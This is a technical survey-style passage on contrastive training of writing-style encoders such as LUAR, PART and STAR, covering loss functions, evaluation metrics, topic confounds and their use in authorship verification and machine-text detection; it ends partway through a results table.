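# Contrastive learning of writing style and its use in detecting machine-generated text

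## Style, topic and the measures used to compare texts

Contrastive learning of writing style trains a neural network to recognise authors by how they write. The network, called an encoder, turns each text into a vector of several hundred numbers. It is trained on pairs of texts, some by the same author and some by different authors, with a loss function that favours similar vectors for same-author pairs and dissimilar vectors for different-author pairs. The resulting vector is called a style representation or style embedding, and the distance between two vectors measures how far the texts differ in style. Researchers built the first of these encoders to tell human authors apart, mostly on social media, where account names provide millions of free author labels. Since 2023 they have also used these encoders to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They reason that a language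 model may have writing habits as steady as a person's, and that an encoder trained only on human authors could then recognise the model as another author.

Both uses depend on the encoder measuring style and little else. This is hard because the most obvious difference between two texts is usually their topic.

### What style is

Style here means a writer's habits of wording, syntax, punctuation and layout, such as which of several available words they choose, how they join clauses, whether they use semicolons and how long their paragraphs run. These habits can vary a lot even when the meaning stays the same. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey updated in September 2026, gives an example from David Hoover, in which "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament" report the same fact. A writer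 who regularly prefers one kind of sentence becomes recognisable by it.

Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues, in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, define a linguistic style as the distinctive patterns in the language of an object of study, such as a person, social group, genre or period. They add that these patterns should not mainly measure meaning, though they may correlate with it. Their example is a person who talks more casually about American football than about ballroom dance.

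Authorship research studies the individual writer. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people who revise machine drafts to sound more like themselves, therefore follows the linguists David Crystal and Derek Davy in defining style as an individual's language habits. It distinguishes style from register, which varies with the situation (a text message, a court filing), and from genre, which depends on the format of the text. Researchers who build systems to rewrite text use "style" more loosely, for any attribute they want to control, such as formality, politeness or even sentiment, and several benchmarks for style representations follow that usage. Wang points out that success at telling formal from informal sentences is not evidence of success at identifying authors.

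Linguists also disagree about whether individuals have their own style. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard holds that every native speaker has a distinct version of the language, an idiolect. Jack Grieve accepts that word counts separate authors but disputes what the counts measure. He compared two opinion columnists of similar background at the same newspaper. One wrote in a narrative manner, with past events and recurring people, while the other wrote expository prose with many noun modifiers. An analysis of function words (such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions) separated the two in largely the same way. Grieve argues that the method detects the slightly different registers that people choose for the same task. Wang does not take sides. The two accounts predict different things, since an idiolect should follow its owner from a newspaper column into a private letter, while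 a preference for narrative columns may not.

### Why topic gets in the way

Topic affects much more than a text's nouns. Wang gives the example of a writer whose available texts are about theatre. The letter pair "th" appears more often in them than in the writer's other work, so a classifier that relies on letter pairs will favour other people's texts about theatre over the writer's own texts about something else.

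In a 2007 study described in Wang's survey, Mikros and Argiri compared two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. Even among ten frequent function words, the use of four varied with topic. The journalist who wrote the longer sentences on one topic wrote the shorter ones on the other. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that did not vary with topic, a classifier identified the topic 49 per cent of the time, which is chance, but still identified the author 93 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent using the full set. So measures that do not vary with topic can still distinguish authors, at least in this very small test of two journalists.

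Genre can affect these comparisons more than authorship does. In an early pilot by Baayen and colleagues, one writer's literary criticism was separated from his crime fiction, while crime fiction by different writers grouped together. Subject matter has a similar effect on neural models. Icard and colleagues ran French and English texts through twelve general-purpose embedding models, and in most of them texts in the same style on different topics lay further apart than texts on the same topic in different styles. Such models can therefore place two authors' texts on the same subject closer together than one author's texts on different subjects.

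Bischoff and colleagues trained classifiers on fan fiction in which each author wrote within particular fictional worlds, then tested them on texts by the same authors set in worlds new to those writers. The accuracy of a simple classifier over three-letter sequences fell from 100 to 44.6 per cent, and that of a support vector machine, a stronger conventional classifier, fell from 98.9 to 67.4 per cent.

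Contrastive training has the same problem, because its objective rewards any cue that groups an author's texts, and people return to the same subjects. The vocabulary of action films identifies a reviewer who writes only about them very well, but that cue fails when the reviewer writes about a comedy. Removing the content words does not fully solve the problem, because they also carry style. On Amazon reviews, Zhu and Jurgens found that a model given only content words verified authors slightly better (a score of 0.795, where 1 is perfect) than a model given everything except them (0.786). Some of the first model's performance must come from subject matter, but some comes from stylistic choices such as a person's preference for "terrific" over "great".

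### One vector, five tasks

Suppose an encoder has turned two texts into vectors $u$ and $v$. Nearly all the work on style representations compares them by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths cancel out.

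Several tasks use this similarity score. In authorship verification, two texts are judged to have the same author if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Attribution assigns a text to the candidate author whose known writing has the most similar vector, and an open version of the task also allows the answer "none of these". Authorship retrieval ranks a large pool of texts by their similarity to a given text, so that others by the same author appear near the top. To find a change of author within a document, one compares its sentences or paragraphs, and a low similarity between neighbours suggests that the author has changed.

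Machine-generated text can be detected in the same way. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) use few-shot detection, which starts from a support sample, a handful of texts known to come from one language model, and scores a new text by its similarity to that sample. In their example, a teacher uses a few essays already recognised as machine-written by their errors, or prompts several language models to produce a sample in advance. Zero-shot detection has no examples from the model in question, so it needs another point of comparison.

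Text length matters in all five. A habit such as favouring a rare word shows only over a stretch of writing, so Rivera Soto and Koch's group let the encoder combine several short texts, each about 128 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), into a single vector. Wang cites a German verification benchmark in which scores rose from about 0.78 on texts of 25 words to almost 1 on texts of 900. The number of candidate authors matters as much. One classical method was nearly always right with two candidates but right 46 per cent of the time with 10,000 bloggers, so an attribution score means little without the number of candidates.

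Researchers represented style as vectors long before they used neural networks. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used counts of function words such as "upon" and "by" to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed Federalist Papers. John Burrows's Delta (2002) compares two texts by their use of the most frequent words in a collection. It expresses each word's frequency as a deviation from the collection's average, then averages the absolute differences between the two texts. In 2017 Evert and colleagues compared variants of Delta on 75 novels in each of three languages and found that the decisive improvement came from scaling all vectors to the same length, which cosine similarity does implicitly. Neural encoders trained on author labels, which don't require anyone to choose the features in advance, followed from 2019. They include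 LUAR, which Rivera Soto and others trained contrastively on Reddit users in 2021. As Wegmann and colleagues note in their survey, learned vectors often perform better than counted features but are usually harder to interpret, a drawback in court, where an expert has to explain the decision.

### How researchers score the comparisons

No particular cosine similarity, such as 0.6, marks the point at which two texts have the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require a threshold. The curve plots the share of same-author pairs correctly identified against the share of different-author pairs mistaken for same-author pairs as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random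 different-author pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of their Reddit encoders was trained without controlling for topic. It scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data but 0.58 when both authors were taking part in the same conversation, so much of its apparent ability to recognise authors came from recognising topics.

For machine text the AUROC can flatter a detector. Take one that catches nothing until it is allowed to flag 5 per cent of human texts, and catches everything from there on. Its AUROC is 0.95, and it is useless to anyone who cannot accept 5 false accusations in 100. Rivera Soto and Koch's group found that their few-shot methods came close to a perfect AUROC even with very few examples, and so reported a partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent. The usual rescaling puts guessing at 0.5 and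 perfection at 1. If $A$ is the area under that narrow strip of the curve,

$$\text{partial AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{A-0.00005}{0.01-0.00005}\right),$$

where 0.01 is the area for a perfect detector and 0.00005 the area for guessing. A detector that catches 80 per cent of machine texts at every false-alarm rate up to 1 per cent has $A = 0.8\times 0.01 = 0.008$, and a partial AUROC of about 0.90. Going the other way, one doubles the score and subtracts 1. A partial AUROC of 0.868 gives 0.736, so the detector catches about 74 per cent of machine texts on average across that range, probably fewer at the strictest settings and more near 1 per cent. Scores that look high on this scale can leave a quarter of machine texts undetected.

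The 1 per cent limit on false alarms is reasonable, because even at that rate a detector can wrongly flag many writers. Suppose a publisher receives 2,000 manuscripts, 100 of them machine-written, and uses a detector that catches 74 per cent of machine texts with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags 74 machine texts and 19 human ones, so people wrote about one in five of the flagged manuscripts. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw describes how detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. She believes this lost her a larger commission, though the client says other factors decided it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns in the same story that an author can lose a publishing contract and their reputation because of a false positive.

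The measure for retrieval is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct text, averaged over all queries. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) used this measure in *STEB*, a benchmark for style representations, to test whether a large language model could be used instead. On a small retrieval task, LUAR scored 0.878, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, scored 0.634 and used more than 750 times as much computation.

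The usual score for clustering texts without labels is the V-measure, the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness. Homogeneity is high when each group contains texts by only one author, and completeness is high when all of an author's texts are in the same group. Putting every text in a single group gives full completeness but zero homogeneity, so the V-measure is 0.

Macro-F1 is used when a system must assign each text a label. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given that label that are actually in the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that are given the label). Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores, with every class weighted equally regardless of how rare it is. If 90 per cent of the texts in a collection are human-written, a detector that labels every text human is 90 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

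## The contrastive objective and the encoder it trains

All of these measures start from the similarity between two vectors. What that similarity captures depends on the loss function, a formula whose value is large when the encoder places texts badly. Training changes the encoder's weights in small steps to lower that value.

The losses in this section all use an anchor $a$, which can be any text in the training data. A positive $p$ is another text by the anchor's author, and a negative $n$ is a text by someone else. Their similarities to the anchor, usually cosine similarities, are $s(a,p)$ and $s(a,n)$.

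### Triplet loss

The triplet loss compares one positive with one negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\bigl(0,\;s(a,n)-s(a,p)+m\bigr)$$

The margin $m$ is a small fixed number. Once the positive's similarity to the anchor exceeds the negative's by at least $m$, the loss is zero and the triplet stops affecting the encoder. Until then, the loss is $m$ minus the difference between the two similarities. With a margin of 0.2 and a positive similarity of 0.8, a negative similarity of 0.6 gives a loss of 0, and a negative similarity of 0.78 gives a loss of 0.18.

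An anchor with ten positives and a hundred negatives gives a thousand triplets, and the loss treats each one separately. Most of them satisfy the margin early in training and then no longer change the encoder, so researchers have to search for the informative ones. *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking* (Khan, Fleming and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR's direct predecessor, an encoder that links Reddit accounts belonging to one person. Its training used a margin of 0.2, Euclidean distances instead of similarities, and semi-hard negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. *Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), a paper on images, says such searches take a lot of computation. It credits Sohn with one of the first ways to avoid them, which was to compare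 each anchor with several negatives at once.

### InfoNCE and the nearest negative

InfoNCE does this with a whole set of negatives $\mathcal{N}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{w_p}{w_p+\sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}}w_n},\qquad w_x=e^{s(a,x)/\tau}$$

The logarithm is natural. The exponential turns the similarity between the anchor and a text $x$ into that text's weight $w_x$, and the temperature $\tau$, a positive number, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the weights. The fraction is the positive's share of the total weight, and the loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1. For each anchor, the encoder must in effect pick out the text by the same author from several candidates. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, describes the training as many small attribution tasks.

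In the usual set-up, which *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes, the negatives for a text are all the other texts in its batch except its positive, so they don't have to be collected separately. A batch is the group of texts that the encoder processes before each change to its weights.

Take a temperature of 0.1, a positive at 0.8 and negatives at 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing by the temperature gives 8, 6 and 2, so

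$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{6}+e^{2}}\approx-\log\frac{2981}{2981+403+7}\approx-\log 0.879\approx 0.13.$$

The positive has 88 per cent of the weight, the negative at 0.6 has 12 per cent and the negative at 0.2 has 0.2 per cent. Now raise the nearer negative to 0.78, as if its author wrote very much like the anchor's. Its weight climbs from 403 to $e^{7.8}\approx 2441$, and

$$\mathcal{L}\approx-\log\frac{2981}{2981+2441+7}\approx-\log 0.549\approx 0.60.$$

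The loss has more than quadrupled, although the positive still ranks first.

The gradient shows how much each text contributes to learning. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{s(a,p)}{\tau}+\log\Bigl(e^{s(a,p)/\tau}+\sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}}e^{s(a,n)/\tau}\Bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(a,n)}=\frac{q_n}{\tau},$$

where $q_n$ is the negative's share of the total weight. Training therefore pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its share. In the first version of the example, the negative at 0.6 gets a push of 10 × 0.119 = 1.19 and the negative at 0.2 a push of 0.02, about 55 times less. After the change to 0.78 the pushes are 4.50 and 0.014, a ratio of about 330. The pull on the positive is the sum of the pushes on the negatives, so it too rises, from 1.21 to 4.51.

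Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2024), in *HALvest-Contrastive*, a study of authorship in academic papers, derive the same gradient and note that InfoNCE concentrates on hard negatives without a separate search for them. The triplet loss does not weight negatives by difficulty in this way, so a triplet that falls short of the margin by 0.18 has no more effect on the gradient than one that falls short by 0.01.

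The ratio of the pushes on any two negatives is $\exp(\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their similarities to the anchor. A lower temperature therefore makes the nearest negative dominate more. In the table, the positive has similarity 0.8, the negatives have similarities 0.78 and 0.2, and only the temperature changes.

| Temperature | Loss | Share of the negative at 0.78 | Share of the negative at 0.2 |
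|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.425 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.119 | practically 0 |

Kulumba and colleagues trained at a temperature of 0.5, where the distant negative is still pushed away about a third as strongly as the near one. LUAR was trained at 0.01. At that temperature, a negative whose similarity to the anchor is 0.1 lower than the positive's gets about one twenty-thousandth of the positive's weight, so the encoder learns almost entirely from the few texts that it nearly confuses with the positive.

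The contrastive objective pushes the nearest negatives away hardest, which is a risk when the labels are wrong, as when one person holds two social media accounts. Texts from the second account would tend to be the nearest negatives, so the strongest push would separate texts by the same person. Kulumba and colleagues regard such false negatives as harmless, citing experiments on images in which they did little damage. The harm should be greater at very low temperatures, though, because a single near neighbour can then receive most of the push.

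### Several positives

If a batch holds several texts by the anchor's author, plain InfoNCE counts all but one of them as negatives. Khosla and colleagues removed this problem in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) by letting labels decide what counts as a positive:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}=\sum_{i\in I}\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in I\setminus\{i\}}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

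$I$ is the set of texts in the batch, and each text $i$ serves in turn as the anchor. Its vector $z_i$ has length 1, so $z_i\cdot z_j$ is a cosine similarity. $P(i)$ is the set of positives, the other texts in the batch by the same author, and $|P(i)|$ is their number. The denominator sums over every text in the batch except the anchor. The loss averages an InfoNCE-like term over the positives, so an anchor with fifteen positives does not count fifteen times as much as an anchor with one.

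Suppose the first example gains a second positive at 0.5. The positive at 0.8 now contributes a term of 0.17 and the one at 0.5 a term of 3.17, for an average of 1.67, so nearly all of the loss comes from the more distant text. The gradient for positive $j$ is $(q_j-1/|P(i)|)/\tau$, which is about −4.6 for the positive at 0.5 and +3.4 for the one at 0.8. Training raises a similarity when its gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive, so here it pulls the distant text closer and, for the moment, pushes the close one away. This happens because the loss is lowest when all of an author's texts are equally similar to the anchor, which favors one tight cluster per author.

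With a single positive per anchor, the formula reduces to InfoNCE. With one positive and one negative, it becomes $\log(1+\exp((s(a,n)-s(a,p))/\tau))$, a smooth version of the triplet loss without a margin.

The choice of loss seems to matter somewhat. Kirby trained TinyBERT, a very small encoder, on fan fiction with six losses. InfoNCE reached 75.3 per cent accuracy at verifying authors, and a pairwise loss with semi-hard negatives reached 70.4 per cent. Two losses that learn a representative vector for each of the 238,815 training authors stayed at 50 per cent, which is chance. Kirby had not tuned the settings for this comparison, which may explain part of the gap between InfoNCE and the pairwise loss. Khan and colleagues found almost no difference between the triplet loss and a loss that optimises the top of the ranking.

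### How LUAR turns sixteen comments into one vector

LUAR's input format comes from Andrews and Bishop (2019), *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*. They grouped each user's posts into episodes, short runs of consecutive posts, and trained an encoder to place episodes by the same user close together. They argued that a person's topics, moods and interests change, while uncommon words, misspellings and patterns of activity last longer. Two episodes from different times share mostly these longer-lasting traits, so the encoder must rely on them to match the episodes.

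Their Reddit training data covered a single month. Khan and colleagues extended it to a year, July 2015 to June 2016, with 300 million comments from 1 million accounts. Each account had between 100 and 1,000 comments, with the upper limit meant to reduce the influence of bots and spammers. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) trained LUAR on the same accounts in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They set no minimum gap between an author's two episodes, but two random draws from a year of comments will usually be weeks or months apart. Their Reddit test comments were all written after the training comments, so an encoder would gain little from memorising the year's topics.

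Each training step starts with 256 episodes, two from each of 128 randomly chosen accounts. An episode has 1 to 16 comments, with longer episodes more likely and an average between 12 and 13. Khan and colleagues had introduced this variation so that one encoder could handle both new accounts with a few comments and old ones with hundreds. The program takes a random 32-token excerpt from each comment, so an episode holds at most 512 tokens.

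SBERT, a version of the BERT language model that turns sentences into vectors, first processes each excerpt separately. It computes a vector for every token, and a weighted average reduces these to one vector of 768 numbers per excerpt. A self-attention layer then replaces each excerpt's vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the episode, with weights that depend on the vectors. Max pooling merges the results into a single vector by keeping the largest value at each position, and a final linear layer reduces that vector to 512 numbers.

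Max pooling suits writing habits that appear only occasionally. Suppose one position in the embedding responded to a misspelling and had a value of 0.9 for one excerpt and 0 for the other fifteen. The average would be about 0.06, while the maximum would be 0.9. Real positions seldom have such a clear meaning, but the arithmetic is the same.

The supervised contrastive loss then compares all 256 episodes at a temperature of 0.01. Each episode has one positive and 254 negatives, so an encoder that could not tell the positive from the negatives would have a loss of $\log 255$, about 5.5. Training updates every weight in SBERT as well as the new layers. For testing, Rivera Soto and colleagues used 16 comments or product reviews at a time, or every paragraph of a fan-fiction story.

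### Why many texts make a better vector than one

Longer samples contain more of a writer's habits. If someone uses an odd spelling in one comment out of 20, a single comment has a 5 per cent chance of containing it, and a run of 16 has a 56 per cent chance of containing it at least once.

Combining texts also reduces the effect of the peculiarities of each one. If every text's vector were the author's typical vector plus an independent random deviation, the average of 16 would deviate a quarter as much as a single one. The actual reduction is smaller because consecutive comments often belong to one conversation and deviate in the same direction.

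Khan and colleagues measured the effect of encoding an author's posts together. An encoder that took 16 posts as a single input reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.632 in finding the same user among 111,396 candidates. A version trained on single posts, which encoded the 16 posts separately and averaged the vectors, reached 0.347, slightly worse than the 0.358 that joint encoding reached with only 8 posts. All of these encoders also used the posting hour and the forum, so the scores do not reflect writing alone, but the comparison still favours joint encoding because both versions had the same information. Joint encoding probably does better because training on single posts forces the encoder to group an author's comments even when a comment contains nothing distinctive.

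Averaging works better with longer texts. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho, 2023), which introduced STAR, reports a test on matching writing samples from 1,616 Reddit authors who were not in the training data. With one text of up to 512 tokens per author, STAR identified the right author 21 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 41 per cent with two texts, 64 per cent with four and 80 per cent with eight.

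A single vector is a poor summary when a person writes in several distinct ways. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, studied 40,000 authors from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia. They fitted each author's document vectors with a mixture of Gaussians,

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where $x$ is a document vector, and each of the $K$ bell-shaped components has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$. They chose $K$ for each author by how well the mixture predicted further documents by that author. One component was best for 21 per cent of the author models, two to four for 61 per cent and five or more for 18 per cent. With all six style representations that they tried, the mixtures attributed documents more accurately than either a single centre per author or a comparison with the nearest known document.

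Some of those components could be topics rather than styles, though this is less likely because the gains persisted with two encoders whose training discourages encoding topic. If the components are styles, the average of a person's posts from a legal forum and a gaming forum may resemble neither. The contrastive objective adds to this problem because it trains toward one cluster per author, so pooling is safest over texts from one setting.

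Reducing each text to one vector also discards detail. Kulumba and colleagues kept a vector for every short run of tokens and scored two passages by matching each run in one with its most similar run in the other. On fan fiction, which was new to the encoder, they tested whether the anchor was closer to the same author's text than to another author's. The encoder was right 74 per cent of the time with vectors for runs of two or four tokens, compared with 52 per cent, barely above chance, with a single averaged vector. The method stores many vectors for each text and needs more computation for each comparison.

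### PART and STAR

Two encoders from the Technical University of Madrid, PART and STAR, take a single longer passage as input, whereas LUAR takes an episode. *PART* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and colleagues, 2022) freezes RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, to preserve its knowledge of language. It trains only a smaller network on top, a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the token vectors in both directions. STAR, its successor, trains the same language model further and adds one dense layer.

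| | LUAR (2021) | PART (2022) | STAR (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training authors | 1 million Reddit accounts | Book authors, more than 10,000 bloggers, about 100 Enron employees | About 73,000 authors of books, blogs, tweets and Reddit posts |
| Input | Up to 16 excerpts of 32 tokens | One passage of up to 512 tokens | One passage of up to 512 tokens |
| Loss | Supervised contrastive, one positive per anchor | InfoNCE, computed in both directions | Supervised contrastive, 15 positives per anchor |
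| Temperature | 0.01 | Learned | Learned |
| Batch | 128 authors × 2 episodes | 2,048 authors × 2 passages | 1,024 authors × 16 passages |
| Negatives per anchor | 254 | 2,047 | 16,368 |

PART computes its loss from a square table of similarities between passages. The rows are passages by 2,048 different authors, and the columns are a second passage by each author in the same order, so same-author pairs lie on the diagonal and all other pairs are negatives. The loss is the average of two terms, one for matching each row to its column and one for matching each column to its row. No author may appear twice in a table, because two passages by that author would then be treated as a negative pair.

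STAR's supervised contrastive loss can use several passages by the same author in a batch. Each batch holds 16,384 passages. Huertas-Tato and colleagues included only authors with more than 16 texts, which suggests that a batch has 16 passages from each of 1,024 authors. The four sources contribute equally to each batch, but there are 1,270 book authors and 52,465 Twitter accounts, so each book author appears about 40 times as often as each Twitter account.

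Because the sources are balanced, three quarters of the 16,368 negatives come from a different medium than the anchor. A tweet has little in common with a page of a nineteenth-century novel, so most of these negatives soon carry almost no weight in the loss. The harder comparisons are with the about 4,080 passages by the other 255 authors from the same source.

### Why the encoder need not learn style

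The formulas contain only similarities, a temperature and author labels, so training rewards the encoder for capturing topic as readily as style. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, a study of LUAR's method, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) warn that sampling a diverse set of authors encourages the encoder to keep each author's lasting features, but does not guarantee that those features are stylistic. Using episodes from different months prevents the encoder from relying on an author's passing interests, but it can still rely on lasting ones.

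Experiments with forum names also show that the objective did not distinguish between how people write and where they post. Andrews and Bishop's encoder had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.20 when trained on only the text of posts and 0.21 when trained on only the names of the forums. For Khan and colleagues, adding forum names to text and posting times raised the score from 0.452 to 0.634. LUAR uses only text, but text can also reveal the forum, since a comment in a chess forum will probably mention chess.

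The nearest-negative effect helps here if the batch contains negatives on the anchor's own subject. Once an encoder separates subjects well, such a negative is likely to be the closest one, and the encoder cannot use topic to push it away. But 128 random Reddit accounts will rarely include two people who write about the same thing, so researchers select training pairs deliberately. Selection reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Kulumba and colleagues gave each anchor a negative from the same academic field, and their encoder still used the field as a cue. Among the passages by other people that it ranked highly, 61 per cent came from the anchor's field, whereas only 20 per cent of random pairs shared a field.

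The choice of training pairs can also cause the opposite mistake, biasing a model against texts that share a topic. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reorder the first 100 results of a search for an author's other work. They paired each query, the text whose author they were looking for, with a positive, a text by the same author on an unrelated topic. When they drew every negative from texts close to the query in topic, the model learned to mark down anything on that topic. It put the right author among the top eight in 34.8 per cent of searches, compared with 42.1 per cent before reordering. Mixing in random negatives and negatives close to the positive raised the figure to 48.3 per cent.

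### More authors and more negatives

A larger training population gives the encoder more varied comparisons over the course of training, while the batch size sets how many it makes at once. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the effect of population size by training LUAR on 100,000 Reddit accounts instead of a million. On fan fiction, which was not in the training data, the share of searches that placed the right author in the top eight fell from 41.6 to 36.7 per cent. An encoder trained on 100,000 Amazon reviewers scored almost the same, at 36.4 per cent.

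Adding Amazon reviewers helped much less. Going from 100,000 to 250,000 reviewers improved the result by 1.1 per cent, and going to 500,000 improved it by a further 1.03 per cent. The researchers had to include people with fewer reviews each to reach these numbers, which may have offset some of the benefit. They themselves attribute the difference to the wider range of subjects that Reddit users write about, which makes an encoder trained on them rely less on topic.

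Adding negatives also has diminishing returns. When Kulumba and colleagues doubled the number per anchor from 256 to 512, the share of searches with the right text in the top 20 rose by less than one percentage point. Judging from the gradient, this is probably because an extra random negative matters only if it is among the few nearest to the anchor, which becomes less likely as the batch gains negatives.

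Very small batches may do more harm. PART's e-mail data came from only about 100 people, which limited the batch size to 64. An encoder trained on those e-mails alone identified the writer among ten candidates 25 per cent of the time, while RoBERTa without authorship training did so 24 per cent of the time. Huertas-Tato and colleagues attribute the weak result to the batch size. But the full PART encoder, which was also trained on books and blogs, reached only 29 per cent on the same e-mails, so the e-mails must be hard to tell apart.

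Kirby's results suggest that the length and variety of the excerpts can matter more than the batch size. With the batch fixed at 1,024, doubling the input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised accuracy from 92.6 to 95.2 per cent. Accuracy reached 98.4 per cent with 4,096 tokens, though the batch was also four times larger. Starting each excerpt at a random word had an even larger effect in tests on the small TinyBERT, raising accuracy from 68.2 to 86.1 per cent, because without it the encoder began to memorise its training texts.

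### Large decoder models as encoders

Until recently nearly all authorship encoders were built on BERT or similar models, which compute each token's vector from the text both before and after it. The models behind chatbots are decoders, which use only the text before it. Huertas-Tato and colleagues chose RoBERTa for STAR partly because they considered the vectors from decoders less sensitive to context.

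Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless used decoders for the first stage of their search system. They averaged the last-layer vectors of all the tokens and added a linear layer that halves the length of the averaged vector. They trained the model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Memory limited each batch to 16 authors with two documents each, so an anchor had only 30 negatives. To get more from these, they grouped the training documents by the similarity of their vectors and filled each batch from one group. Most negatives were therefore close to the anchor, and the loss weights close negatives most heavily.

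The task was the difficult one of matching documents by the same person across genres, such as instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news report about earthquakes. Agarwal and colleagues again measured the share of searches that placed the right author in the top eight, using one collection of long documents and one of medium-length documents. The earlier best encoder, built on RoBERTa-large with about 0.3 billion parameters, scored 26.0 per cent on the long documents and 34.0 per cent on the medium ones. Qwen3, a decoder with 0.6 billion parameters, was not clearly better, at 27.5 and 30.6 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 35.7 and 51.7 per cent, and Mistral, with 12 billion parameters, scored 42.1 and 59.9 per cent.

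Size therefore explains the improvement better than the switch to decoders does. But the Mistral encoder trains about 20 times more slowly than RoBERTa-large and takes about six times as long to encode a text. It was the largest model the researchers' hardware could handle, so they could not test whether accuracy keeps rising beyond 12 billion parameters.

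## Choosing training pairs so that topic does not reveal the author

A simplified model shows how the choice of training pairs affects the amount of topic that an encoder learns. Suppose that the similarity between an anchor $a$ and another text $x$ is a weighted sum of how alike they are in style and how alike they are in topic:

$$s(a,x)=\alpha\,\mathrm{style}(a,x)+\beta\,\mathrm{topic}(a,x)$$

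Contrastive training widens the gap between the positive's similarity and the negative's, which is

$$s(a,p)-s(a,n)=\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{style}}+\beta\,\Delta_{\text{topic}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{topic}}$ is the positive's likeness to the anchor in topic minus the negative's, and $\Delta_{\text{style}}$ is the same difference for style. With random pairs $\Delta_{\text{topic}}$ is above zero, so training raises $\beta$. If the positive and the negative are equally close to the anchor in topic, the term vanishes and $\beta$ has no reason to grow. If the negative is closer, training lowers $\beta$, perhaps below zero, and the encoder comes to treat a shared topic as a sign of different authors. Real encoders do not add up two separate terms, but the sign of $\Delta_{\text{topic}}$ is still a useful guide to what a set of pairs will teach.

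Researchers lower $\Delta_{\text{topic}}$ with hard positives, which are texts by the anchor's author on a different topic, and hard negatives, which are texts on the anchor's topic by someone else. To find either kind, they need a proxy for topic.

### Matching negatives by conversation, field or language

Wegmann and colleagues used conversations to control for topic. They trained their encoder, which later papers call CISR, on Reddit posts from 2018, taken from 600 conversations in each of 100 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Each training example has an anchor post, a second post by the same person (the positive) and a post by someone else (the negative). They trained three versions of the encoder, drawing the negative from the anchor's conversation, from anywhere in its subreddit, or from the whole collection. All three used the same 210,000 anchors and positives, so they differ only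 in their negatives.

Later papers sometimes describe this set-up differently. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the positive as a text by the same author on a different topic, but in the original procedure it is any other post by that author. In the training data, 27 per cent of positives come from the anchor's own conversation and 56 per cent from its subreddit. CISR therefore uses hard negatives but does not choose its positives to be hard.

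Wegmann and colleagues devised a test called STEL-or-Content to see what the encoders had learned. Each item has an anchor sentence and two candidates, one in the anchor's style but on a different topic, and the other a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. The score is the share of items in which the encoder places the style match closer to the anchor. Guessing gives 0.5, and an encoder that follows content alone scores near 0. RoBERTa scored 0.05 before any training on authorship. The table gives the results for encoders trained with the triplet loss.

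| Source of negatives | AUROC, different authors in one conversation | AUROC, different authors at random | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Same subreddit | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
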